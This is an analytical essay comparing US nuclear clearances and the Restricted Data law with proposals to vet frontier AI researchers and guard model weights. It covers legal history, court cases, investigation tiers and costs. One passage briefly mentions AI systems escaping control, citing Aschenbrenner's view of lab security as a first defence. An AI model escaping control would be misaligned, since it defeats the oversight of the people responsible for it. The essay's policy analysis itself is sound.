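# Nuclear security clearances and Restricted Data as a model for vetting AI researchers

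## How the United States came to control nuclear secrets and the people who knew them

A security clearance is a government's permission for a person to see secret information. In the United States, clearances for nuclear weapons work have their own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which placed most information about nuclear weapons in a legal category called Restricted Data and required a clearance to see it. The Department of Energy (DOE) now runs the system. Investigators look into an applicant's life, and officials then decide whether to grant access.

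Since 2024, several writers on AI policy have proposed security clearances, or something close to them, for the people who build the most capable AI systems. They often cite the nuclear programme as a precedent. How far that precedent applies to AI depends on what the nuclear controls were and how they supported each other.

### From voluntary silence to statute

Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government told them to. In February 1939, weeks after German chemists showed that the uranium nucleus could split, the physicist Leo Szilard started asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their papers on fission. The effort failed that year, mainly because of poor communication with the French group, according to Quist's history *Security Classification of Information*. In June 1940 a committee of American scientists began to review fission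 papers before publication and to send the sensitive ones only to a small circle.

The results that scientists in the United States withheld included the finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists also tested graphite, but they got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if it had had the American figures.

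Formal rules followed within months. President Roosevelt had set up a civilian body, the NDRC, to bring scientists into weapons research, and its leaders had to persuade sceptical officers that professors could keep secrets. Staff swore an oath of allegiance, chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and key employees needed clearance from the Army or Navy. The NDRC also adopted compartmentalisation, dividing each project so that people learned only what their tasks required. Its secretary later judged that the rule had not needed to be so rigid, though he thought it had made the armed services more willing to share their secrets.

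The Army took over the bomb project in June 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, who strictly enforced compartmentalisation. People received only the information their jobs required. For the first time in the United States, such controls applied to many employees of private companies and universities. Quist records that the controls significantly delayed the work at least once, and cites an alleged near-accident at a uranium separation plant where workers did not know enough about what they were handling.

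After the war, Congress had to decide how much wartime atomic secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, would have restricted related technical information but not basic science. Legislators found the two hard to separate. In early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada, and Congress chose to tightly control nearly all information about atomic energy. The Act became law on 1 August 1946 and transferred control of the whole field from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

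The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act on 30 August 1954, chiefly because American industry wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civil nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress had written the old law on the assumption that helping a country build reactors would bring it closer to a bomb, but it now accepted that risk and relied on safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts material to military use. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave civil regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Control of the secrets passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration in January 1975, and then to the Department of Energy (DOE) under an Act of 1977.

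### Information, people and material

These laws led to controls on information, people and special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium). The controls depended on each other. Clearances required a law defining what uncleared people could not see, and that law would have done little if anyone could take a job with access to the secrets. Controls on material were a safeguard if both failed.

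Building a bomb took more than a design. It also required kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large industrial plants could produce in the 1940s. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers still had to build a production reactor and a chemical separation plant before their first test in August 1949. Stolen information could shorten that work but not replace it. The need for material delayed a state as large as the Soviet Union for some time, and it made a bomb nearly impossible for a small country or a private group. The Atomic Energy Act therefore also treated knowledge of how to produce the material as secret, since a cheap production method would have weakened this barrier.

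### What there is to control in AI

Model weights, algorithmic know-how and computing power play a comparable part in AI. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic know-how means knowing how to train a capable model, and it is held in code, documents and people's heads. Computing power comes from specialised chips, and a handful of firms make the most advanced ones.

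Computing power is the closest equivalent to plutonium, because chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. Model weights have no nuclear counterpart. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* brought the subject to a wide audience, asks readers in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) to imagine that the Nazis had received an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison is fair up to a point. A thief with the weights skips the expensive training run and needs only enough chips to run the finished model.

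It is unclear whether this has already happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches. A theft could have gone unnoticed, or a company could have kept it quiet.

Know-how may matter more than model weights, at least for now. Aschenbrenner argues that the unpublished methods of American companies could be worth as much to a rival as having ten to a hundred times the computing power. He also thinks these secrets can be protected, because probably only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough.

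Computing power and know-how are less separate than this suggests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s, a common data-centre chip, can supply. No inspector could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team trying to advance the frontier still needs a great deal of hardware, which is easier to spot. For current AI systems, controlling chips can therefore partly limit development, as controlling plutonium did for nuclear weapons.

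### If capable AI needed little computing power

That would change if someone found a way to train capable general AI on modest hardware. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects this to happen. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he takes the human cortex to be a fairly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify. People use it to run businesses and invent sciences, so some algorithm can do these things, but he doesn't believe today's large language models ever will. He guesses that the right algorithm would need only about one consumer gaming chip to reach human level, including all of its training. He estimates that once it showed clear promise, reaching superintelligence (AI far better than humans at essentially everything) would take another 0 to 30 person-years of work.

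If Byrnes is right, controlling chips would achieve little. He expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system, and he thinks it is only marginally useful for governments to know where the big data centres are. Of the three nuclear controls, governments would lose the one on material and have to rely on those covering knowledge and the people who have it.

Byrnes does not propose vetting. He thinks the dangerous work consists of researchers playing with toy models and publishing the results, and he calls regulating that "a hell of an ask". He does see some use for secrecy, since a group far ahead of the rest could keep its algorithm to itself, which might give it months for testing. Vetting people on this ground would also be difficult because nobody can tell before the discovery which of many obscure projects matters, and afterward the knowledge could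 spread faster than any investigation could proceed.

The premise is disputed. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety expect language models to lead to superintelligence without such a break. His earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, acknowledges a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that puts the computing needs orders of magnitude higher, but also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, has claimed that very little computing power would be enough. In the replies to the LessWrong copy of *Foom and Doom 1*, one reader objects that the boldest claims rest on intuition alone. Another points out that several rival designs have matched the standard one without clearly beating it, which would suggest that most gains come from scale. No experiment has settled the matter, so a vetting scheme that depends on the premise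 would guard against something that may not happen, and how much effort it deserves depends on how likely one thinks Byrnes is to be right.

### Who has proposed clearances, and against whom

Most proposals do not need that premise. They start from the companies that exist now and from the spies who may be targeting them.

Aschenbrenner wants weights and algorithmic secrets protected, above all from the Chinese state, but also from Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists. Research staff would hold clearances and face integrity tests, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave. They would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility that governments use for their most sensitive material. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes such buildings as having thick walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection, and areas where even fitness trackers are forbidden.

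He admits that he is no expert on clearances and offers the list only as a sample of what security against states would require. He responds more convincingly to the complaint that such measures would slow companies down. A measure that slows one company by 10% hurts it against its competitors, so no company will adopt it alone. But the country does better if all of them adopt it, which is an argument for a compulsory scheme.

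Although Jason Ross Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, his *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) proposes secrecy rules for some AI models, tiered by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, companies would have to disclose safety evaluations, and the government would enforce secrecy for weights and novel methods. Only high-risk models would require federal vetting and clearance for staff, along with a new system for classifying the models and the methods used to build them. A model's tier would depend on traits such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning.

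Arnold is mainly concerned with Chinese theft and sabotage, and then with Russian intelligence. He relies on a report by the firm Gladstone AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that China and other powers have likely penetrated the American companies. This is consistent with the absence of any confirmed theft of model weights, but it does not prove that a theft took place.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also names weights and research ideas as the core secrets and cites clearances and reliability programmes as models for guarding them. But it calls security against a rival superpower implausible and aims instead to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who might release weights out of conviction. This goal is more modest than Aschenbrenner's, and it changes what an investigator would look for, because an employee who believes that all models should be open may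 have no foreign ties.

Other proposals give vetting a smaller place:

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first have companies tell the government how they protect their models, and would tighten the rules as capabilities grow. By its account no company could yet reliably stop insiders or criminal syndicates.
- Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call for personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, because companies face state-level threats that none can meet alone. It does not appear among the ten priorities that their experts ranked as most important. Several of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services, as they disclose.
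- RAND, a research organisation, studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, for lessons. It warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

The idea has also reached government. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel vetting among the forms of support for AI companies.

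### Stopping theft and stopping dangerous work

Nearly all of these proposals aim to prevent theft. Vetting for that purpose means judging whether a person might give secrets to someone else out of loyalty, for money or under pressure. Only people with access to the weights or the know-how need to be vetted.

Some authors instead want to stop dangerous work no matter who does it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would restrict research contributing to frontier AI as well as the use of chips. They argue that if governments controlled only computing power, AI would still advance through better algorithms and data. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens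 of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough to monitor. He says this holds only while humans do most of the research, and he expects AI systems to take over a growing share.

Proposals often treat these aims as one. Aschenbrenner presents tight security both as protection against China and as a first defence against AI systems that escape control. But the aims can conflict. A loyal citizen with a spotless record will pass a clearance investigation and may then spend years on research that the treaty would forbid. Aschenbrenner thinks that keeping weights from China would more or less require a government project, with cleared staff working behind walls. The first threat on Scher's list is a secret government project to build superintelligence, and the secrecy that protects such a project from spies would also hide it from inspectors.

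The nuclear programme could largely avoid this choice, because controlling plutonium and enriched uranium held back both a foreign state with stolen drawings and a domestic group with its own ideas. In AI, controlling chips can do the same only as long as dangerous systems need a lot of them. A clearance is a condition of access to something that the government or a company holds, so it does not restrict a researcher who works at home on an original idea and has never asked for such access.

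## Defining what is secret

A clearance system depends on a decision about which information requires a clearance. Congress itself made that decision for nuclear weapons, and its definition includes information that the government never produced or held. A physicist who designs a nuclear bomb at home therefore faces legal limits on sharing the design, even if he has never applied for a clearance. No comparable law covers someone who independently invents an AI algorithm.

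### The three parts of the definition

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Quist describes it, defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

**Weapons.** The U.S. Code defines an atomic weapon as a device using atomic energy whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. The missile that carries the device doesn't count if it is a separable part. "Design" covers drawings, specifications and the research data behind them, so experimental results can be as secret as a finished blueprint.

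The test of purpose would not work for AI, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital, a bank and an army. Lawmakers would need some other criterion, such as the computing power used to train the model or its results on tests of dangerous abilities.

The part on **material** covers methods for making plutonium and enriched uranium, and the list of materials is open-ended. The definition in *50 USC 47f*, a neighbouring statute, includes any other material that the government finds to be special nuclear material under the Act, so officials can add a material without a new law. The nearest equivalent in AI would be methods for making advanced chips.

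Read literally, the energy part of the definition covers information about every nuclear power station. Officials have since declassified most of that information, and DOE now presumes that information about civilian power reactors is unclassified. Features found only in military reactors, such as those that drive submarines, are still presumed classified. An AI law with an equally broad clause on use would initially cover information about ordinary commercial products, and officials would then have to declassify it category by category.

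### Born secret

With most government secrets, an official decides that a piece of information needs protection and marks it. Restricted Data needs no such decision, because anything that fits the definition belongs to the category as soon as someone creates it, whoever they are. Lawyers call this reading of the Act "born secret" or "born classified".

The phrase appears nowhere in the Act. Quist points out that the Act doesn't even call Restricted Data classified; that can only be inferred from its provisions on declassification. The legislators of 1946 do not seem to have foreseen how broadly the Act would be read. They fixed the category by statute so that officials could narrow the scope of the crime but never widen it. As Senator McMahon explained, the AEC could only take information out of the category. The argument for secrecy from birth is that a discovery might matter so much that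 it needs protection immediately, before any official has heard of it.

The Act forbids people to pass Restricted Data to anyone not authorised to receive it, but it does not forbid them to create it. In theory, a person could invent something and then have no right to keep the notes. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists to design a bomb from published sources. It first obtained Q clearances, the higher of two permissions for access to Restricted Data, for the physicists because the law would treat their own ideas as secret.

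The government has softened the born-secret doctrine for research on enrichment methods other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge. Such work can begin in the open and, under procedures dating from notices of 1967 and 1972, becomes secret only when it shows a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material. For AI, this is a more useful precedent than the doctrine itself, because it lets early research proceed and sets a point at which secrecy begins.

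### Taking information out

Section 142 of the Act governs how information leaves the Restricted Data category. DOE must declassify data that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and must continuously review the whole category. The 1946 test was stricter because it let the AEC release only information that would not adversely affect security. Quist explains that Congress changed the wording in 1954 to get more information released.

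DOE and the Department of Defense can jointly decide to move information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons, such as their yields and where they are deployed, to a category called Formerly Restricted Data. This information is still secret, but military personnel can see it with their ordinary military clearance. The two departments must agree before anyone publishes it, and if they disagree, the President decides. A similar transfer, agreed with the Director of National Intelligence, lets intelligence agencies handle information about other countries' nuclear programmes.

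An AI scheme would probably need an intermediate category like this. Many more people operate a model than know how to train one, and requiring all of them to hold the highest clearance would be slow and expensive.

### The current DOE rule

DOE first put its classification policy for Restricted Data into regulations in 1998. The current version, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), is Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under it, new information that fits the definition is "born secret" only in the sense that it is presumed secret until DOE's Director of the Office of Classification has examined it. The Director can confirm the classification only if releasing the information could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt.

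The Director weighs seven considerations. Several concern harm, such as whether the information would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon. Others favour release, such as the information's value to public debate and economic growth. The Director must also consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system.

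Officials start from lists of presumptions:

- Detailed weapon designs and the details of critical steps in making nuclear material are presumed secret.
- Basic science is presumed open, including mathematics, physics and engineering.
- General descriptions of how a production process works are also presumed open.

Officials may not use the category to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The ban on restraining competition would matter in AI, where a company might welcome a secrecy order against a rival's research.

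Quist, writing about the 1998 version, doubted that the Act allows officials this much discretion. If information is secret from its creation, no official can decline to classify it, only declassify it later. In practice, he said, officials consider whether to classify and whether to declassify together.

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that information generated without a government contract is Restricted Data, and neither can delegate the decision. It must be in writing, and DOE must announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but does not have to reveal any details.

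The rule may not be permanent. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. The department withdrew that measure on 9 July 2026 after critical comments, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a matching proposal was still pending. If Part 1045 lapsed, the Act's definition would still apply, without the rule's safeguards for private work.

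### Why ordinary classification does not reach private AI research

Most other American government secrets are classified under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official can classify information under the order only if four conditions are met. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. The information must also concern one of the subjects listed in the order. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosing it could cause.

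| | Restricted Data | Executive Order 13526 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Act of Congress | Presidential order |
| Start of secrecy | Creation of the information | Decision by an authorised official |
| Private information | Covered, if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary so decides in writing | Outside the order unless the government owns or controls it, or had it produced |
| End of secrecy | Decision to declassify; no automatic date | Usually a date or event that the official sets at the start |

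The condition about ownership and control excludes most AI research from the order. A company that trains a model with its own money, on computers it owns or rents, owns the weights, so no official can classify them under the order, however dangerous the model is. The order could apply if the government ran the project or paid for the work under contract, so the government-led effort that Aschenbrenner expects would also solve this legal problem.

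Covering independent AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act covers independent bomb research would probably take a new Act of Congress, not just a revised order. A president can use the order to direct the executive branch and set terms for people who accept government secrets, but an order alone cannot make it a crime for a private researcher to publish an original idea.

### What happened when the government claimed private work

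The government has claimed control over private nuclear information several times, and most people complied. Quist describes two early cases. In 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s four companies were researching gas centrifuges under permits that gave them access to secret data. The AEC asked them to stop, and they did.

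#### KMS Fusion

KMS Fusion, a company in Michigan, wanted to produce energy by compressing and heating small pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers. The physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb. Around 1970 the AEC claimed the work as Restricted Data, although the company was spending its own money. The company's leading physicist, Keith Brueckner, had been an AEC consultant, and part of the dispute was whether his ideas drew on secrets he had seen in that role. Under the born-secret reading, the AEC did not have to prove any connection.

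KMS Fusion negotiated an agreement that let it continue under the AEC's security rules. In 1974 it reported that it had produced fusion neutrons with a laser, a result that government laboratories were also pursuing. The case shows that secrecy need not stop private research, but that a company may have to bargain with a government agency working in the same field for permission to use its own discovery.

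#### United States v. Progressive

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland had no clearance, but he used published material and interviews to work out an account of how a hydrogen bomb operates. The Department of Energy obtained a draft, concluded that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March 1979 the government sued to stop publication.

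American courts very rarely let the government block a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in an earlier case the Court had suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

The judge, Robert Warren, thought that Morland's article fell within that kind of exception. He accepted that it was not a guide to building a bomb at home, but found that it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, a greater harm than the damage to free speech from wrongly blocking it. He therefore granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily banned publication while the case continued.

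The court heard the sensitive evidence in closed session. Morland and the editors could not attend because they had declined clearances, which would have limited what they could later write. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they had heard.

The information did not stay secret for long. A researcher working for the defence found government reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in weapon design, set out his own account in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped the case the next day, saying there was nothing left to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

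No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so it remains unsettled whether the born-secret reading is constitutional and whether the government can suppress a new account assembled from public facts. Quist describes the case as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. Supporters of a similar law for AI can point out that a judge granted the ban, but it lasted about six months, and the publicity encouraged other people to look for the same secret.

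#### SILEX

SILEX is a laser method of enriching uranium developed by the Australian company Silex Systems. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that some privately generated information about it was Restricted Data. According to Quist, this was the first such decision under the 1998 regulation.

Silex Systems had good reason to cooperate because it was already working with an American enrichment company and needed government approval to bring the method to market. The centrifuge companies also depended on the AEC for permits. A large AI company may similarly want government contracts or help with security. An independent researcher who needs nothing from the government would have less reason to comply and might refuse, as *The Progressive* did when the government asked it not to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

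### Patents and source code

The United States has one other law that can make a private invention secret, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the Act, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for losses caused by an order.

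This law applies to privately funded inventions, so it could cover an AI training method. But it depends on the inventor filing for a patent, and many AI companies keep their best methods as trade secrets, while an academic may publish without filing. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by requiring anyone who makes an invention useful for producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the government, unless a patent application already describes it. An AI law meant to reach inventors the government doesn't know about would need a similar duty to report, and would have to define the covered inventions clearly enough for those inventors to know the duty applied to them.

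Any such law would also have to survive a free speech challenge. The best-known case about code began when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and told him he needed a licence to publish his work internationally. He sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the trial court held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed by two votes to one, reasoning that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas. The panel found the export licensing scheme unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to the courts. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before any rehearing,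 and the case ended without a final ruling on the old rules.

*Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than people often assume, although another federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code. In AI, a ban on publishing a paper or readable training code would face the most serious constitutional challenge. A court might treat model weights more like a machine than a text, because they are billions of numbers from which a human reader learns almost nothing. No court has decided this for the weights of a powerful model.

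### Applying a nuclear-style definition to AI

Congress could adapt the wording of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to make secret "all data concerning the design, training or weights of highly capable AI models", except data the government had released. The effect would vary greatly with the kind of information.

A definition modeled on that of Restricted Data could easily cover a frontier model's weights, which are a specific set of files that the company knows how to locate. The words "all data concerning" would also cover test results, safety reports and perhaps the model's answers to customers, so the law would need exceptions for these. A company can keep unreleased weights secret because customers can use a model without receiving a copy. Weights already published online, such as those of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, can't be made secret again because anyone may have saved them.

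The word "training" would also cover an unpublished training method, along with much ordinary research. The method's mathematics may also improve a weather forecast or a medical scanner. Using DOE's distinction between a general description and the details of critical steps, the government could protect exact settings, code and records of failed attempts while leaving the general principle open.

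Secrecy would probably be temporary, because employees remember methods when they change jobs and other teams may find them independently. Scher's evidence on recent methods suggests that many research groups could afford to find them. A year's delay could still be valuable in a fast-moving field.

Read literally, the definition would cover published papers on a model's architecture, or basic plan, because it makes no exception for published work. The best-known example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The definition would also cover the textbooks, university courses and software that use the same design. Keeping the design secret would be impossible, and trying would do harm. Under Part 1045, people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or expand on secret information that they see in public. A similar rule in AI would prevent the most knowledgeable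 researchers from discussing material that any student can read.

One person might test a new learning algorithm on one workstation. Whether the definition covers the algorithm depends on the meaning of "highly capable". If the law used a threshold of computing power, it would not cover the algorithm. If it used potential ability, it might cover the algorithm from the moment of invention, but it could also cover thousands of student projects and failed ideas, and even the inventor might not know whether it applied.

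Secrecy would be possible only if the inventor recognised the danger and told nobody except the government. DOE waits until a new enrichment method shows "reasonable potential" before classifying it, but the same rule would help less with AI. A promising enrichment experiment still has to grow into an industrial plant, which gives officials time to act. If Byrnes is right about how little hardware is needed, a successful test on the workstation could already be nearly the finished system.

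### A narrow or a broad definition

A narrow definition might cover only the weights of models above a stated threshold and the detailed records of their training. Researchers would know what they could publish, and security staff could focus on a small number of valuable files. A narrow definition would also be easier to defend in court, where the government would have to explain the harm from disclosing a specific item.

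The main objection is that a narrow list goes out of date. DOE has to review its classification guides, the detailed lists of what is secret, only once every five years, and AI methods can change completely in that time. A spy can also use a precise list to decide what to steal. DOE reduces this problem by limiting even its unclassified guides to people who need them, but researchers outside the system cannot follow a list they are not allowed to read.

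Supporters of a broad definition can answer that nobody knows in advance which discovery will be dangerous, and that an attempt in 1946 to leave basic science uncontrolled failed. Officials can later release information that the law restricted unnecessarily, but they cannot make a secret safe again once it has been published.

But releasing information later has drawbacks too. In the early years of the AEC, scientists often could not tell what they were allowed to publish, and critics urged the agency to list in detail what they could. In 1946 the government already held most of the important nuclear secrets, and the new law kept them where they were. Much of modern AI, by contrast, rests on published work that researchers in many countries use every day. A broad American law would restrict only Americans' use of that knowledge.

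The narrow definition is better for the AI systems that companies build now, provided officials can add a method to it within months of finding evidence that the method is dangerous. The argument for a broad definition is strongest if one person with a workstation can make the decisive discovery, but the government would then be least likely to hear of the discovery in time.

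## Choosing who must be cleared and investigating them

Even under a narrow AI secrecy law, a company would still have to decide which employees may open the protected files, and someone would then have to investigate those employees. For nuclear weapons, section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids access until the investigation has been done.

### What section 145 requires

Section 145, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, bars a person from Restricted Data until investigators have reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC has found that access "will not endanger the common defense and security". DOE now makes that finding for weapons work. Because the finding is a prediction, officials can refuse access to someone who has done nothing wrong.

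The section also requires a company that wants a nuclear contract or a licence to run a reactor to promise in writing that it will keep its staff away from Restricted Data until the government has cleared them. An AI company, by contrast, usually decides alone who may see its model weights.

Congress allowed some exceptions to the investigation requirement. DOE inherited the AEC's power to give someone access before the investigation if doing so is "clearly consistent with the national interest". Since 1961 the government has also been able to rely on another agency's investigation, if that agency granted the person a clearance based on it. In a declared war, or after a national disaster caused by an enemy attack, people may see Restricted Data while their investigations are under way. Another section of the Act allows a Defense Department clearance in place of DOE's when soldiers or defence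 contractors need Restricted Data for their duties.

The Act assigns ordinary investigations to the Office of Personnel Management, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has since taken over the work. If an investigation raises doubts about someone's loyalty, the FBI must carry out a full field investigation. The FBI also investigates everyone in a special access program, which protects information under tighter rules than are usual for its classification level.

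Section 145 allows the depth of an investigation to vary by job. It requires written standards that take account of where the work is done, the kind of work and the importance of the Restricted Data. This is why DOE can have two levels of clearance.

### What Q and L clearances open

The government grades secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do. A Q clearance makes a person eligible to see Restricted Data at all three grades and to handle special nuclear material in the amounts and forms most useful for a bomb. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential grade, other classified information up to Secret, and nuclear material in smaller amounts or less usable forms. Most weapon designers therefore need a Q clearance.

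Before filling a post, officials assess how much harm its holder could do. According to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, this assessment determines the tier of the investigation, and the tier determines what data investigators collect. There are five tiers. L and ordinary Secret clearances require Tier 3, while Q and Top Secret clearances require Tier 5.

Tiers 2 and 4 are for "public trust" jobs. RAND explains that people in these jobs need no classified information, but their poor judgement or misconduct could harm government operations or public confidence. A Tier 4 investigation costs about three-quarters as much as a Tier 5 investigation. The United States therefore already investigates some people in depth without giving them access to classified information, which is a useful precedent for AI companies, whose privately funded model weights fall outside ordinary classification.

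Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, tells agencies to clear no more people than they need. Managers may be tempted to clear more, since cleared staff are easier to deploy. The order also forbids agencies to request a clearance just so that someone can move freely around a controlled building.

A clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified information, but the person must also have a need to know, which means that the job requires the particular information. A chemist with a Q clearance who works on uranium cannot get warhead drawings out of curiosity. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) counts defence personnel who are eligible for access separately from those who currently have it. An AI company that cleared its whole staff and then gave everyone access to the same shared drive would be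 leaving out the need-to-know requirement.

Executive Order 12968, not Section 145, limits ordinary eligibility to American citizens. An agency may give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a specific project, but only if it can investigate the previous ten years of the person's life and the government could release the information to the person's country. A top tier modelled on the Q clearance would exclude many researchers at AI companies because of their citizenship alone.

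### A Q investigation from start to finish

People can apply for a Q clearance only if a DOE office or contractor sponsors them for a job that requires one. A contractor first does its own checks, including references, degrees and a drug test, and then sends DOE a written justification.

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, and gives fingerprints. The form asks for ten years of addresses and jobs, and for details of relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental health history. Lying on it is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only the job.

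Investigators then compare the answers with records held by the FBI, credit agencies, courts, police forces, former employers and universities. These checks are cheap. DCSA (2025) charges agencies that order them separately $10 for an FBI fingerprint check, $12 for a credit report and $24 for a search of the FBI's investigation files.

Interviews cost far more. An investigator goes through the form with the applicant, then talks to supervisors, colleagues, neighbours and sometimes a former spouse. These people may know about a gambling habit or a grudge that appears in no database. DCSA charges $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the applicant and $424 for each personal source. A Tier 3 investigation normally includes an applicant interview only if something in the file calls for one, which explains most of the price difference between the tiers. A Q clearance does not normally require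 a polygraph, but DOE can demand one for some especially sensitive posts.

Finally, the investigators report their findings to DOE without recommending a decision. DOE officials then adjudicate the case, which means they formally judge the file using published criteria. People who pass enter continuous vetting, a programme of automated and repeated record checks.

### Times and prices

The prices below are DCSA's current prices for agencies outside the Defense Department, including DOE, and took effect on 1 October 2026. The times are averages for defence contractors.

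| | Tier 5 (Q or Top Secret) | Tier 3 (L or Secret) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | $5,890 | $455 |
| Continuous vetting, per month | $6.95 | $6.95 |
| Opening the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigating | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudicating | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total wait | 243 days | 197 days |

The investigation price excludes adjudication, which DOE does itself. The Defense Department pays DCSA $350 more for a Tier 5 case that includes adjudication. DCSA also adds $990 when investigators' findings require inquiries abroad, and $1,056 when they require an interview in a Tier 3 case. Both charges would be common at an AI company with an international staff.

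The processing times are harder to compare, because the government has measured them in several ways. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), an article on ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret for October to December 2025. These figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA has since begun to average all cases, and the table uses the new figures, which ClearanceJobs reported around September 2026. The difference between 227 days and the table's 243 therefore does not show that the process slowed down.

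The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA cut the time for high-risk investigations, which include those for Top Secret, from 157 days to 60. These figures understate the full wait because they exclude the slowest tenth of cases and the time officials spend opening and adjudicating cases. In the newer averages for contractors, adjudication takes longer than investigation, although the council describes investigation as the longest phase. Hiring more investigators would therefore shorten only the investigation phase, which is about 40% of the wait.

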